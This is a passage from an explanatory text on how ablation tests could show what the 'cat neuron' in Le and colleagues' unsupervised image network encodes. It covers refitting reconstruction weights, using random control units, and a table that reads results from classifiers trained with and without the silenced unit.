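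A better test would refit $W_2$ after removing the filters. If the error on cat faces then returned almost to its old level, the remaining filters would carry nearly the same information. The test would also repeat the procedure with random pools that contribute about as much to the reconstruction, and compare the error on cat faces with the error on dog faces, human faces and backgrounds. The third stage reconstructs the second stage's output rather than pixels, so the comparison would use the positions in that output that correspond to the face.

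The other option is to train a simple classifier on the top-layer units to separate cat faces from dogs, foxes, human faces and random photographs. The researcher would first silence the cat unit without changing the classifier, then train a new classifier on the remaining units, and test both classifiers on new images.

| Extra loss on cats, classifier unchanged | Extra loss on cats, classifier retrained | Interpretation |
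|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The unit carries information about cats that the classifier can't get from the other units |
| Yes | No | The first classifier relied on the unit, but other units carry the same information |
| No | No | The classifier doesn't need the unit, perhaps because its neighbours are near-copies |

"Extra" here means greater than both the loss on other images and the loss from silencing random units with similar activity and the same receptive field. The same design would work for the body unit, using the control set for human bodies described earlier.

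Le and colleagues also built a related network that could classify images. They trained it without labels on YouTube and ImageNet images, then added classifiers for ImageNet's categories on top of its highest layer. They first trained only the classifiers and then adjusted the whole network, which may have changed what its units responded to. The best time for an ablation would therefore be between those two steps. A researcher would have to find the best cat unit in this network, then silence it and compare how much performance drops on ImageNet's cat categories and on its dog categories. This would show only how the added classifiers use the unit.
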